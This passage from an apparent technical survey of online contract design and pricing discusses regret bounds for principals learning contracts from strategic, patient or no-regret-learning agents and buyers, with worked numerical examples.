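The principal does not know $Q$, so she cannot tell which contract belongs to a label. She instead runs one copy of a simple rule for every label on a grid. In the example, each copy offers a bonus close to its label minus the success rate it has seen so far. The copy with label 1.1 raises its bonus towards 0.9 as long as the agent succeeds only 20 per cent of the time. Once the bonus passes 0.5, the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the copy lowers it towards 0.5, so it settles near the best contract. Some labels, such as 0.9, belong to no contract, and the bonuses their copies offer swing back and forth across the jump. A bandit algorithm divides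 the rounds among the copies according to what they earn. A grid of spacing $\varepsilon$ needs about $\varepsilon^{-(m-1)}$ copies, so regret is of order $\varepsilon T+\sqrt{T\varepsilon^{-(m-1)}}$, which is of order $T^{m/(m+1)}$ for the best $\varepsilon$.

The lower bound uses a problem in which one region is slightly better than the others, among about $\varepsilon^{-(m-1)}$ regions that each take about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to test. This construction needs only one type of agent, but he must have very many actions, for example more than 250,000 when there are three outcomes and a million rounds.

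The upper bound is also of little practical use because it includes the cube of a logarithm. For two outcomes and a million rounds, this factor alone is about 124,000, which makes the bound far larger than $T$. A principal whose task either succeeds or fails does better with the grid of shares.

### Restrictions that make learning faster

If the agent has only a few actions, the principal can try to identify them. *Learning Optimal Contracts* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) uses an algorithm called Discover-and-Cover, which posts the same contract many times and records how often each outcome occurs. If the frequencies resemble those from an earlier contract, the algorithm treats the agent's action as the same, and otherwise it adds a new action to its list. It then uses binary search between pairs of contracts to find the boundaries where the agent switches actions. Within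 each region, his action is roughly constant and a linear program finds the best contract. Finally, the algorithm moves the contract slightly in the safe direction, in case the boundaries are slightly wrong.

For $m$ outcomes and $n$ actions, regret is of order $m^nT^{4/5}$, times a polynomial in $m$, $n$ and the largest payment allowed. The principal must cap payments because the best contract may promise a very large payment for some outcome, and she cannot discover this by trying smaller ones. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that without a cap, no fixed number of rounds is always enough to find a near-optimal contract.

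Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, study an agent who either works or shirks. The principal knows how each choice affects the outcomes and what it costs a standard agent, but not the agent's type, a number that multiplies the cost. The agent works if doing so raises his expected pay by enough to cover his cost. For each possible increase in expected pay, the principal can compute the cheapest contract that creates it, so she has to search over only one number.

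An evenly spaced grid of gaps could fail, because a small increase in the gap can be expensive. If work raises the chance of success only from 0.50 to 0.51, widening the gap by 0.001 requires raising the bonus by 0.1, which costs her 0.051 on average. Poiani and colleagues instead space the grid so that the expected payment rises by ε at each step. Regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$ for any number of outcomes, even if an adversary picks the types. No algorithm can do better, even if the types are random.

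If the type never changes, regret falls to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. The principal finds the type by binary search, but she must repeat each test because the outcomes are random. If the outcome probabilities under work and shirking differ by Δ in total, a test takes about $1/\Delta^2$ rounds. A wrong contract loses her at most about Δ per round, so she loses at most about $1/\Delta$ per test. If Δ is below $1/\sqrt T$, she can pay nothing throughout and lose at most about $\sqrt T$. Poiani and colleagues prove that $\sqrt T$ is the best possible order. This is much more than the $\log\log T$ that a seller loses to a myopic buyer with a fixed value, because the outcomes here are random.

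Such types also help when the agent has more than two actions. *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (2025) achieves regret of order $T^{3/4}$ if the types are random and do not cluster too closely around any one value.

Zuo replaces the list of actions with a continuous level of effort. If the cost of effort curves upwards more sharply than the probabilities of better outcomes do, a small change in a contract changes the agent's effort only slightly, and profit no longer jumps. The principal can then use standard bandit methods for smooth functions, whose regret is of order $T^{(z+1)/(z+2)}$, where $z$ measures how large a region of contracts is nearly optimal. If $z$ is as large as $m-1$, the rate is $T^{m/(m+1)}$ again. Smoothness simplifies the algorithm but improves the rate only if few contracts are close to the best one.

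Zuo obtains more when all agents are identical and effort has diminishing returns, because the principal can then recover the agent's costs from linear contracts alone. At each share, the agent works until an extra unit of output costs him that share. For example, suppose his average output equals his share, and the principal tries shares of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.5. She multiplies each increase in output by the share before it and adds up the results, which gives a lower bound of 0.10 on his cost at a share of 0.5. Using the share after each increase instead gives an upper bound of 0.15. The true cost is 0.125. She also sees how often each outcome occurs at each level of effort, so she can compute a good general contract.

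Finding a contract within ε of the best takes about $1/\varepsilon^6$ rounds, regardless of the number of outcomes. If the principal then uses that contract for the rest of the game, her regret is of order $T^{6/7}$. During the search she may have to offer shares above 1, which lose her money.

The last column of the table shows when each exponent is lower than the general $m/(m+1)$.

| Restriction | Order of regret | Lower exponent with |
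|---|---|---|
| Constant number of actions, one type | $T^{4/5}$ | 5 or more outcomes |
| Work or shirk, known probabilities, varying type | $T^{2/3}$ | 3 or more |
| Work or shirk, known probabilities, fixed type | $\sqrt T$ | 2 or more |
| Random types that multiply cost | $T^{3/4}$ | 4 or more |
| Identical agents, smooth costs, diminishing returns | $T^{6/7}$ | 7 or more |

### When the tasks change from round to round

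In contextual pricing, a seller can learn a buyer's weights on an item's features with regret of order $\log\log T$ if the buyer is myopic and his value has no random part. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games*, ask whether the same regret is achievable when the agent has more than two actions. Their principal offers linear contracts and can tell from the outcome which action the agent took. She knows the reward from each action. The action's cost is a weighted sum of its features, and she has to learn the weights.

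With just three actions and two features, regret is at least of order $T^{1/4}$, because one action can keep the principal from learning the cost of another. Suppose the agent can do nothing, do a familiar task with reward 0.6 and cost 0.1, or do a new task with reward 1 and unknown cost $c$. Without the familiar task, he would do the new task for a 0.8 share of the reward whenever $c$ is at most 0.8. With it, he does the new task at that share only if $c$ is at most 0.42, and even at a share of 1 only if $c$ is at most 0.5. The principal cannot tell a cost of 0.6 from a cost of 0.9, since the agent does the familiar task either way.

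Feng and colleagues call an action that no linear contract can induce degenerate. If every round offered the same three actions, this would not matter, because the principal could never use the new task anyway, and regret would still be of order $\log\log T$. When the actions change, however, a later round may offer a task whose cost depends on the same weights, without the familiar task beside it. She then has to set a share without the information that earlier rounds would have given her if she could have induced the new task.

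The familiar task also gives her a safe income, since she can always earn 0.5 from it by offering a share of 1/6. The adversary in the proof has to balance hiding information against giving her this income, and the best balance yields the exponent 1/4. For a million rounds, $T^{1/4}$ is only about 32. With $d$ features and four actions, the lower bound grows to order $T^{1/2-1/(2d)}$.

Their algorithm finds the weights that fit the agent's past choices and uses the ones that would be most profitable for the principal. It then offers the best share for those weights plus a little extra. Its regret is at most of order $T^{1-1/(2d+1)}$. Together with the lower bounds, this puts the true rate for $d=2$ features between $T^{1/4}$ and $T^{4/5}$. The lower bounds assume that an adversary chooses the available actions, so a principal whose tasks arrive at random might learn faster.

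## Contracts for an agent who plans ahead

Suppose a task is worth 1 to the principal and costs the agent 0.3. She offers him a share of the value, and he either does the work or refuses. She does not know his cost, so in each of the first $n$ rounds she draws a share at random from 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. After that, she always offers the share that earned her the most per offer. A truthful agent works for any share of 0.3 or more, so she settles on 0.3 and keeps 0.7. If he refuses every share below 0.6, she settles on 0.6 and keeps 0.4.

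While she is learning, he gives up 0.1 whenever she offers 0.4 and 0.2 whenever she offers 0.5, or 0.03 per round on average. Once she has settled, he earns 0.3 per round instead of nothing. In a long game the refusals pay if

$$\frac{0.3\,\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\;>\;\frac{0.03\,(1-\gamma^n)}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma^n>\frac1{11}.$$

They are profitable for him whenever she learns for less than about 2.4 of his effective horizons, which means γ must be above 0.976 if she learns for 100 rounds and above 0.9976 if she learns for 1,000.

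The agent can also choose how large a share to demand. At γ = 0.99, if the principal learns for fewer than 110 rounds, his best choice is to hold out for a share of 0.9. However long she learns, he can refuse 0.3 without losing anything and get 0.4 instead. She can reduce this extra payment by trying shares that are closer together.

The agent's surplus at share β is $\beta-0.3$, the same as for a buyer who values an item at 0.7 and pays the principal's cut, $1-\beta$. So as long as the result shows whether the agent worked, the pricing rules for a buyer with a fixed value carry over, as does the lower bound of $T_\gamma/12$ on worst-case regret. Contracts raise new problems when effort is a matter of degree, when results are noisy, or when the agent's abilities change from round to round.

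### How much an unsuspecting principal can lose

Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, study an agent who has convinced the principal that he has certain abilities and costs. She does not suspect him and offers the contract that would be best if he did have them. To keep up the deception, he must produce the results that an honest agent with those abilities would produce.

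If the principal cannot check the agent's costs, the agent can take the whole surplus by pretending that his only options are to do nothing or to take the most valuable action at a cost equal to its entire expected reward. In the opening example, he claims a cost of just under 1, receives just under 1 and keeps almost 0.7. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 7, high effort yields 6 on average and costs 2, so the surplus is 4. An honest agent keeps 0.5 of it, leaving 3.5 for the principal, while a deceptive agent keeps nearly all of it.

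Even if the principal can check costs, the agent can still hide abilities and waste effort. Suppose success is worth 1 to her and he can succeed every time at no cost. If she knew this, she would pay him nothing and keep 1. He can instead show her a range of success rates from $1/e$ to 1, wasting just enough effort at each that she earns $1/e$ whatever share she offers him between 0 and $1-1/e$, about 0.63. When her cut is $p$, his success rate is $1/(ep)$, the same curve that gave the seller's worst case. If she breaks ties in his favour, she offers him 0.63. He then succeeds every time and wastes effort worth 0.26, and they each keep 0.37.

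Deng and Li prove that an agent with verifiable costs can always secure at least $1/e$ of the largest possible surplus. The principal's share can be arbitrarily small, but if the agent's most productive action yields at most $L$ times as much as his least productive one, excluding doing nothing, she gets at least a share of order $1/\log L$. She never gains from being deceived. These results apply once her beliefs have settled. How long the agent needs to bring her beliefs to that point, and how patient he must be, depend on how she learns.

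### Learning a share from an impatient agent

Zuo shows how the principal can learn a linear contract without being deceived. The agent chooses an effort $a$, which is the mean of the random output. Zuo adapts the delayed elimination that Haghtalab and colleagues used for prices. The principal starts with $K$ evenly spaced values of the agent's share $\beta$ and drops the unprofitable ones, again using only results that are at least $D$ rounds old. Zuo's pseudocode compares the shares by their average output, which would favour the largest, but the principal has to compare them by her profit, which is the output times $1-\beta$.

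The guarantee depends on three assumptions about the agent. First, he discounts the future. If his payoff in a round is at most 1, the delay limits his later gain from a lie to $\gamma^D T_\gamma$, as it does for a buyer.

Second, his cost is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at some minimum rate. An effort that differs by δ from his truthful choice then loses him at least $\lambda\delta^2$ in the current round, for some constant λ. Together, the two assumptions give

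$$\lambda\delta^2\le\gamma^D T_\gamma .$$

With a delay of $D=\log(T^2T_\gamma/\lambda)/\log(1/\gamma)$ rounds, he never shifts his effort by more than $1/T$, so all his distortions together change her profit by at most about 1. The delay is nearly twice as long as a seller's because a small change in effort lowers the agent's payoff only in proportion to the square of that change. If his cost is $a^2/2$, then λ is 1/2, and a million rounds require a delay of 291 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 3,277 at γ = 0.99. The delay depends only weakly on λ, since a cost curve a thousand times flatter adds only 66 rounds at γ = 0.9.

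The third assumption is that her profit has a single, smoothly rounded peak as the share varies. This limits the loss from trying only $K$ shares to order $T/K^2$, and about 16 shares are enough for a million rounds. Strategic regret is then of order

$$\sqrt{T\log T}+\frac{\log(T\,T_\gamma/\lambda)}{\log(1/\gamma)}\,\log T .$$

The first term is the regret against a myopic agent under the same assumption, and the second is the regret added by the agent's patience. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the first is about 3,700. With λ = 1/2, the second is about 2,200 at γ = 0.9 and 26,000 at γ = 0.99.

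The agent in the opening example violates the second assumption. At a share of 0.3 he is indifferent between working and refusing, so he can lie without losing anything and change the output from 1 to 0.

### What a choice from a menu reveals

Offering a single share gives the principal one noisy result per round, but *Learning in Online Principal-Agent Interactions* (Han, Albert and Xu, 2023) shows that a menu can reveal far more. The principal wants to find out which of a finite list of types the agent is. She already knows each type's costs and how likely each of that type's actions is to produce each outcome.

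The principal's menu contains every contract within a small distance of some base contract. If the distance is small enough, the agent's action does not depend on which contract he picks. He therefore picks the one that adds most to the payments he is most likely to receive, and his choice reveals how likely he is to receive each payment.

In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 7, a single choice is enough to distinguish two agents if the menu contains all contracts within a distance of 0.1 of a base contract that pays 0, 1 and 3. An agent whose moderate effort yields 1 or 7 with equal probability picks the contract that adds 0.071 to each of the two positive payments. An agent whose moderate effort yields 7 three times in four picks the one that adds 0.032 to the payment for 1 and 0.095 to the payment for 7.

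The method cannot separate types that differ only in their costs, because those types pick the same contract. It also doesn't help with a menu of shares, because every agent takes the largest share. When the principal's choice reduces to a single number, Han and colleagues give algorithms that halve the list of types in each round. Without a list of types, menus reduce the number of rounds from order $n^3$ to order $n^2$ for an agent with $n$ actions, if the principal already has, for each action, a contract that induces it.

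Their agent picks the menu item that is best for him in the current round, but an agent who plans ahead might not. In the example, the first agent loses only 0.0075 by picking the second agent's contract. If the principal infers his type from that choice and uses it to set his pay for the rest of the game, he could gain more later than he loses now. At γ = 0.9, and with at most 1 to gain in each later round, the principal would have to wait 69 rounds before acting on his choice to ensure that lying doesn't benefit him. With a wider menu, the agent loses more by lying, but he may then change his action along with his contract, which makes his choice harder to interpret.

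### An agent whose type changes every round

Wu and colleagues combine menus with delay in *Learning to Lead*. Their agent draws a new private type each round, which affects both his payoffs and the principal's. The principal has a finite list of $d$ actions, which could be contracts. Each round, she announces a policy that assigns a lottery over her actions to every type he might report. He reports a type, she draws an action from the matching lottery, and he then takes a hidden action.

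The agent's report is in effect a choice from a menu of lotteries, and its label has no fixed meaning. An agent of type 2 may report type 1 because he prefers that lottery. The principal has to infer from these choices what each type wants.

Rescaling a type's payoffs or adding a constant to all of them does not change his choice among lotteries, so Wu and colleagues represent each type's preferences as a direction. A lottery that departs slightly from equal odds also has a direction. Among lotteries that depart equally far, the agent picks the one whose direction is closest to his own.

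With three actions, the directions lie on a circle. Suppose there are three types, at 40, 100 and 250 degrees, and the principal wants to know whether any type lies between 0 and 45 degrees. She offers lotteries at −22.5, 22.5 and 67.5 degrees. Only the type at 40 degrees is closest to the middle lottery, so when an agent picks it, she learns that the sector contains a type. She then tests the two halves of the sector in the same way and finds the type between 22.5 and 45 degrees. Twenty halvings locate a direction to within about 0.0003 degrees. With more than three actions, she finds the angles one coordinate at a time and then matches up those that belong to the same type.

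Once she knows the directions, she can calculate which policies lead each type to choose the lottery meant for him. She then searches these policies for the most profitable one. Her expected profit is linear in the lottery probabilities, so she estimates it by regression on her own past rewards. She uses optimistic estimates of profit so that she tries promising policies. She also uses only policies under which each type prefers his own lottery by a small margin, for every set of directions that fits her data, because without the margin a slight error about his preferences could lead a type to switch lotteries and her profit could drop sharply.

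In each round, the principal must observe the report, the action she drew and her own reward. She must also know her list of actions and how many types there are. She does not need to see the agent's true type, his hidden action or his payoffs.

Several assumptions make this possible. Every type must occur with positive probability, or a test could miss it. No two types may have the same or exactly opposite directions. For each action the principal takes, each type must have a single best hidden action, so that a long enough delay leaves the agent no reason to take any other. There must also be some policy under which every type strictly prefers his own lottery.

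Regret is of order $\sqrt T\,(\log T)^3$. Wu and colleagues contrast this with the slower rates for learning general contracts, and attribute the difference to the extra information in the reports. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues measure regret only against policies built from a finite list. With the same list, an ordinary bandit algorithm with delays should reach order $\sqrt T$ against the best single contract. The reports allow the principal to match a more demanding benchmark, the best policy that treats different types differently.

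The method needs very long games. In a game of a million rounds, the published algorithm uses 531,441 rounds to find the directions. It then updates the policy 5,712 times, repeating each policy for 81 more rounds. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, this 81-round delay means the agent will sacrifice at most 0.004 in any round at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 it does not restrict him at all. The principal does not know γ, so she lets the delay grow with the length of the game. At γ = 0.99, the delay would limit the agent's sacrifice to 0.01 only in games of more than $10^{16}$ rounds. Even with a constant of 1, the regret bound falls below $T$, the number of rounds, only after about 24 million rounds, and the actual constant grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

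### Rivals instead of impatience

All these methods rely on the agent discounting future payoffs, but Collina and colleagues do not assume discounting. Their principal has $k$ agents who value the last round as much as the first. In each round she hires one of them or takes an outside option worth nothing, and she offers the same contract every time. In their example, a college endowment chooses among fund managers, with an index fund as the outside option. A manager's effort raises the expected return by an amount that depends on conditions such as the market, which may change in any way. The managers may be wrong about what to expect.

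The principal picks agents with a monotone bandit algorithm, which means that a better past result, with everything else unchanged, never lowers an agent's chance of being hired later.

Suppose an agent's cost of effort $a$ is $a^2/2$ and he gets half of what he produces. In a single round he does best with an effort of 0.5, which earns him 0.125. An effort of 0.3 earns him only 0.105 and makes him less likely to be hired again. He may well choose an effort above 0.5, because that improves his chance of later work. In equilibrium every agent therefore works at least as hard as a myopic agent would.

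The regret guarantee follows in two steps. The bandit algorithm earns nearly as much as the principal would have earned by always hiring the best agent, given how hard each agent was actually working. An agent with a guaranteed contract for all $T$ rounds would have worked only at the myopic level, so the principal also does nearly as well as if she had given the best agent such a guarantee. With the algorithm that Collina and colleagues build, regret against this benchmark is at most

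$$2\sqrt k\,(\log k)^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}.$$

For four agents and a million rounds, this is about 137,000, or 0.14 per round, when returns lie between −1 and 1. The exponent comes from the construction of a monotone algorithm that uses only the hired agent's results.

Rivalry is only part of the explanation, because the contract never changes and the argument would also work for one agent and the outside option. In the opening example, the agent held back to get a larger share. Here his share is fixed, so holding back can only lose him work. But the principal does not learn what share to offer. If she fixes it at 0.2 in the example, an agent who works at the myopic level earns her 0.16 per round, while the best share would earn her 0.25. The benchmark uses the same poor share, so the difference does not count as regret.

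The guarantee covers equilibria in which each agent's effort may depend on past conditions but not on what his rivals did. Collina and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists. The theorem does not cover other equilibria, which may depend on threats between agents. But the benchmark requires only the myopic level of effort, and agents who merely agreed to compete less would have no obvious reason to drop below it.

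### When agents cannot owe money

A fund manager with a linear contract shares in losses as well as gains, so after a bad year he would owe money to the endowment. Most real contracts rule this out, a condition called limited liability. Collina and colleagues have the principal keep a running balance for each agent. She adds the agent's share of each gain or loss, and at the end she pays any positive balance and forgives any debt.

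If debts are forgiven, an agent who is deep in debt with few rounds left gains nothing from a modest return, so he may stop working. To keep debts small, the principal needs an algorithm with low swap regret, meaning that she could not have done much better by replacing one agent, in every round in which she hired him, with some other choice. Since the outside option returns zero, the returns from any one agent cannot add up to a large loss on average. If his share is α and the swap regret is $S$, his expected balance is at least $-\alpha S$.

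The algorithm must also be monotone. Collina and colleagues found that the standard algorithm for low swap regret is not monotone, but the newer TreeSwap algorithm is. They adapted TreeSwap to a principal who sees only the hired agent's results. They conclude that the earlier equilibria remain approximate equilibria with the tab. The principal's regret still grows more slowly than $T$, though they give no explicit rate.

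One step of their proof has a gap. They bound the agent's average balance, but his gain from forgiveness is his average debt, counting a positive balance as zero. If his balance is equally likely to be 100 or −100, his average balance is zero, but forgiveness is worth 50 to him on average. A swap-regret bound that held with high probability, not only on average, would close the gap.

With the tab, agents also have to wait until the last round to be paid. To pay them as they go, the principal would need an algorithm with low swap regret over every final stretch of the game as well as over the whole game. Collina and colleagues know of no monotone algorithm with that property.

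### Cases without a bound

The largest gap concerns contracts with a separate payment for each outcome. Ai and colleagues showed that regret must be of order $T^{m/(m+1)}$ for $m$ outcomes, even against a myopic agent. For a single agent who plans ahead, Zuo only sketches a method and states no regret bound for it. The principal would learn the agent's costs from linear contracts, wait, and then post the contract that looks best.

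It may be possible to prove a bound if the principal combines a delay with the small shift of payments towards rewards that protects her from the agent's slightly suboptimal choices. This combination might cover agents with few actions and noisy results, whom Zuo's convexity assumption excludes.

For a single agent who does not discount, the pricing results imply that a principal who is learning what share to offer him cannot avoid regret proportional to $T$ in the worst case. Whether she can do better with several such agents is open. If she learned the share and chose the agent at the same time, good work at a share of 0.5 would make her more likely to hire the same agent at 0.5, but less likely to offer him 0.6. An agent might then hold back, and the monotonicity argument would no longer rule this out.

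Han and colleagues count the rounds a principal needs to identify an agent's type by offering menus. They leave open how much she earns over the whole game and how well she can learn from a menu of limited size.

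## Buyers and agents that follow a learning algorithm

To plan ahead, a buyer must know how the seller will use his responses. Search engines rarely publish how they set reserve prices, so an advertiser may instead use software that tries different bids and favours those that have worked well. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a buyer who runs a no-regret algorithm and never considers how his bids affect later prices, while the seller knows this and plans ahead. The motivation was evidence that most bidders on Microsoft's Bing behave much like no-regret learners.

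The buyer draws a new value each round from a known distribution. For every bid he might make, the seller sets his probability of getting the item and the price he pays, and she can change both from round to round. She can always post the best fixed price. Any no-regret buyer soon learns to buy whenever his value is above that price, so her average revenue per round approaches what a truthful buyer would pay. Whether she can earn more depends on his learning algorithm.

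### Mean-based learning

Let $\sigma_{i,t}$ be the total that option $i$ would have earned over the first $t$ rounds. An algorithm is ε-mean-based if, whenever

$$\sigma_{i,t}<\sigma_{j,t}-\varepsilon T$$

for some other option $j$, it chooses option $i$ in round $t$ with probability at most ε. It is mean-based if ε goes to zero as $T$ grows. With ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, an option that is more than 10,000 behind another gets a probability of at most 1 per cent. Hedge and EXP3 have standard versions that are mean-based.

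A buyer whose value varies runs one copy of the algorithm for each value. Each bid's total payoff counts every past round equally, so the algorithm can keep favouring a bid that did well in early rounds long after it has become a bad choice.

### Free items first, high prices later

Braverman and colleagues give an example in which the buyer's value is 1/4 in half of the rounds on average, and is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1 in the rest. The best fixed price earns 1/4 per round. Suppose the seller instead allows only bids of 0 and 1. A bid of 0 gets the buyer nothing. A bid of 1 gets him the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half.

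| Value | Total for bidding 1 after the free half | Loss per round at a price of 1 | When he stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $T/8$ | 3/4 | Round $2T/3$ |
| 1/2 | $T/4$ | 1/2 | Round $T$ |
| 1 | $T/2$ | 0 | Never |

From round $T/2$ to round $2T/3$ the buyer pays 1 whatever his value, which earns the seller $T/6$. In the last third he buys half the time, which earns her another $T/6$. Her total is $T/3$, a third more than the best fixed price would earn. The buyer has no regret in the usual sense. With a value of 1/4 or 1/2 he ends with a surplus of zero, the same as if he had never bid.

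The seller can do better by offering more bids, each with its own free and expensive periods. Braverman and colleagues show how to time these periods so that the buyer buys in every round but gains almost nothing, which leaves the seller with nearly the buyer's whole value, here close to $T/2$. One schedule, fixed before the first round, works against every mean-based algorithm and every distribution of values.

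*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several buyers with values from the same distribution. This problem is harder because the seller must give the item to whoever values it most, even while it is free, to collect the full value.

### Learning from the buyer's own lower values

In the example, the buyer keeps paying 1 for an item worth 1/2 long after he has stopped paying 1 for an item worth 1/4. If he had stopped at round $2T/3$, as he did at the lower value, his surplus at a value of 1/2 would have averaged 1/6 per round instead of zero.

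Braverman and colleagues build this comparison into the buyer's algorithm. For each value, the buyer has low regret against every fixed bid and against bidding as he does at each lower value. If he has $m$ possible values and starts from an algorithm with regret δ, the seller can earn at most order $m\sqrt{\delta T}$ more than the best fixed price would. When δ is of order $\sqrt T$ and $m$ is fixed, this bound is of order $T^{3/4}$.

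As in Amin and colleagues' lower bound, the proof turns the repeated game into a truthful one-shot sale. A buyer who has no regret about not imitating a buyer with a lower value would also gain nothing by reporting that lower value in the one-shot sale.

### Bidders who never overbid

The free-item scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid 1 for an item worth 1/4 to him. In a first-price auction he has no reason to bid above his value. Braverman and colleagues show that the seller can then earn less, but still more than with the best fixed price.

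With the same three values, suppose a bid of 1/2 always wins and costs 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 wins nothing in the first third of the game and then wins and costs 1/4. The revenue at each value is as follows.

- At a value of 1/4, he bids 1/4 and pays in the last two thirds of the game. The seller earns $T/12$.
- At a value of 1/2, he bids 1/2 for the first third and then switches to 1/4. She earns another $T/12$.
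- At a value of 1, the higher bid gains him 1/2 per round from the start. The lower bid gains 3/4 per round but starts late, and its total catches up only in the last round. He pays 1/2 throughout, and she earns $T/8$.

The total is $7T/24$, or about 0.292 per round. A buyer with a value of 1 ends with an average surplus of 1/2. In a truthful sale he would need at least 2/3, because he could claim a value of 1/2 and get the 1/6 surplus of a buyer with that value, plus 1/2 because the item is worth that much more to him. An ordinary learner compares his result only with fixed bids, so the seller does not have to leave him the additional 1/6.

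Braverman and colleagues prove that the best scheme against such a buyer is a first-price auction whose reserve falls over time, and they compute its revenue with a linear program. Suppose the buyer's value follows the skewed distribution for which every fixed price from 1 to $H$ earns the same revenue. The best fixed price then earns 1, the auction earns on the order of $\log\log H$, and the buyer's average value is on the order of $\log H$. When $H$ is 485 million, these are about 1, 3 and 20, ignoring constants.

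### A generous share, then no pay

A worker new to a team also has to learn what their effort brings. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) study a principal who knows that her agent is a mean-based learner. They consider the full-extraction auctions impractical, but find that the best linear contract is simple. The principal offers one share of the outcome for part of the game, then pays nothing.

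In one example, success is worth 1. The agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort that costs him 1/6 and succeeds half the time, or make a high effort that costs him 1/2 and always succeeds. He makes a moderate effort if his share of the value of success is at least 1/3, and a high effort if it is at least 2/3. The principal earns an average of 1/3 per round at either of these shares, and no fixed contract earns more.

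Now suppose she offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the game. The agent chooses high effort, and she earns 1/3 per round while he earns 1/6. She then cuts his pay to zero. At that point, moderate and high effort both have a running total of about $T/12$, and doing nothing has zero. High effort now loses 1/2 per round and moderate effort only 1/6, so he immediately switches to moderate effort. Moderate effort's total takes the remaining $T/2$ rounds to reach zero, so he works unpaid until the end, and the principal gets 1/2 per round in this half. Over the whole game she averages 5/12 per round, 25% more than with the best fixed contract, and the agent averages zero.

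After $t$ rounds, the running total for an action with success rate $R$ and cost $c$ is $t(\bar\beta R-c)$, where $\bar\beta$ is the average share so far. The agent therefore responds to the average share rather than the current one. In the example, the average falls gradually from 2/3 to 1/3 while the current share is zero.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that an abrupt cut of this kind is the best sequence of linear contracts against a mean-based agent. If the principal were still paying something during the decline, she could move that pay to an earlier round, which would keep the agent at the higher effort for longer and leave the final average share unchanged. If contracts can set a separate payment for each outcome, an abrupt cut is not always best. In an example with four actions and four outcomes, it earns the principal at most 0.753 per round, while another sequence earns at least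 0.764. Guruganesh and colleagues know of no general method for finding the best sequence.

### How both sides can gain

The agent in this example is no better off than if he had done nothing. But the cut in pay can also make a generous contract worth offering. Consider an agent with four actions.

| Effort | Chance of success | Cost | Share at which he chooses it | Principal's profit at that share |
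|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The best fixed contract is the smallest one, which earns the principal 0.11 per round and the agent nothing. The best sequence pays a share of 0.9 for five sixths of the game and then zero. The agent works hard until the cut. His average share then falls from 0.9 to 0.75, so he makes a medium effort until the end. The principal averages 0.15 per round and the agent 0.08. The agent still gains overall because he earns 0.14 in each paid round and loses 0.22 in each unpaid round, and there are five times as many paid rounds.

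Guruganesh and colleagues prove that both sides can gain over the best fixed contract in a non-negligible set of problems, and that the gains can be arbitrarily large. A more sophisticated learner would be worse off in these cases. If the agent stopped working as soon as his pay stopped, the principal would not offer 0.9, and the agent would be left with the contract that earns him nothing.

### When the principal does not know the end date

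The principal must cut pay at the right time. In the three-action example, if the game ends when she makes the cut, she has earned only the ordinary 1/3 per round. If the game lasts twice as long as she expected and she keeps paying nothing, the agent stops working and her average drops to 0.21.

She can limit her losses by offering a share of 1/3 once the planned end has passed. This keeps him at moderate effort and earns her 1/3 per round, so she keeps her $T/12$ lead over the best fixed contract but adds nothing to it. That lead is 25 per cent at the planned end and 2.5 per cent if the game lasts ten times as long.

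More elaborate plans have the same problem. A high average share lets the principal pay less than the agent's effort requires for a while, but doing so lowers the average. To raise it again she has to overpay, and the longer the game has lasted, the more rounds this takes. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that no sequence of contracts, even a random one, can keep a percentage advantage of ε at every possible end date if the last possible date is $e^{C/\varepsilon}$ times the first, for some constant $C$. With a narrower range, some advantage remains, though it may be tiny.

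### Why low swap regret removes the advantage

The agent who works unpaid has no ordinary regret, since no single action would have earned him more over the whole game. But he would have gained $T/12$ by doing nothing in exactly those rounds in which he made a moderate effort. Swap regret counts such gains. If he takes action $i_t$ in round $t$ and action $i$ would have earned him $r_{i,t}$, it is

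$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r_{\pi(i_t),t}-r_{i_t,t}\bigr),$$

where π may replace each action with any other, wherever it occurred. A learner has no swap regret if this grows more slowly than $T$.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that the leader cannot exploit a learner with no swap regret in a game where the learner has no private information. She cannot average much more than the Stackelberg value $V$, which is the most she can earn per round by committing to one mixture of actions and letting the follower respond. To see why, let α be the mixture of actions the leader used across all the rounds in which the learner chose some action $b$. Because he has no swap regret, $b$ must be almost a best response to α. The leader could therefore have earned about as much by committing to α in a one-round game, so she averages at most about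 $V$ in those rounds. The same holds for each of his other actions, so over $T$ rounds she earns at most $VT$ plus a term that grows more slowly than $T$.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) attributes the protection to how the learner handles old data. A learner with low swap regret keeps a separate record of the rounds in which he took each action. When the agent in the contract example switches to moderate effort, he starts a new record that contains only unpaid rounds, so he soon gives up.

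With only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to protect the learner, because the only additional swap exchanges the two actions and its gain is the sum of two ordinary regrets. It therefore protects an agent who can only work or shirk, but not the three-action agent above. With more than two actions, low swap regret is also necessary. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without it, the leader can gain order $T$ more than her Stackelberg value in some game.

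The protection can take a long time to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which the leader earns 1 if she plays Up and the follower plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The follower gets a small amount $d$ more from Right than from Left, so the leader's Stackelberg value is zero. If his swap regret is $r$ per round, with $r$ at most $d$, she can earn up to $r/d$ per round. For example, with $d=0.01$ and $r=0.001$, she can earn up to 0.1 per round.

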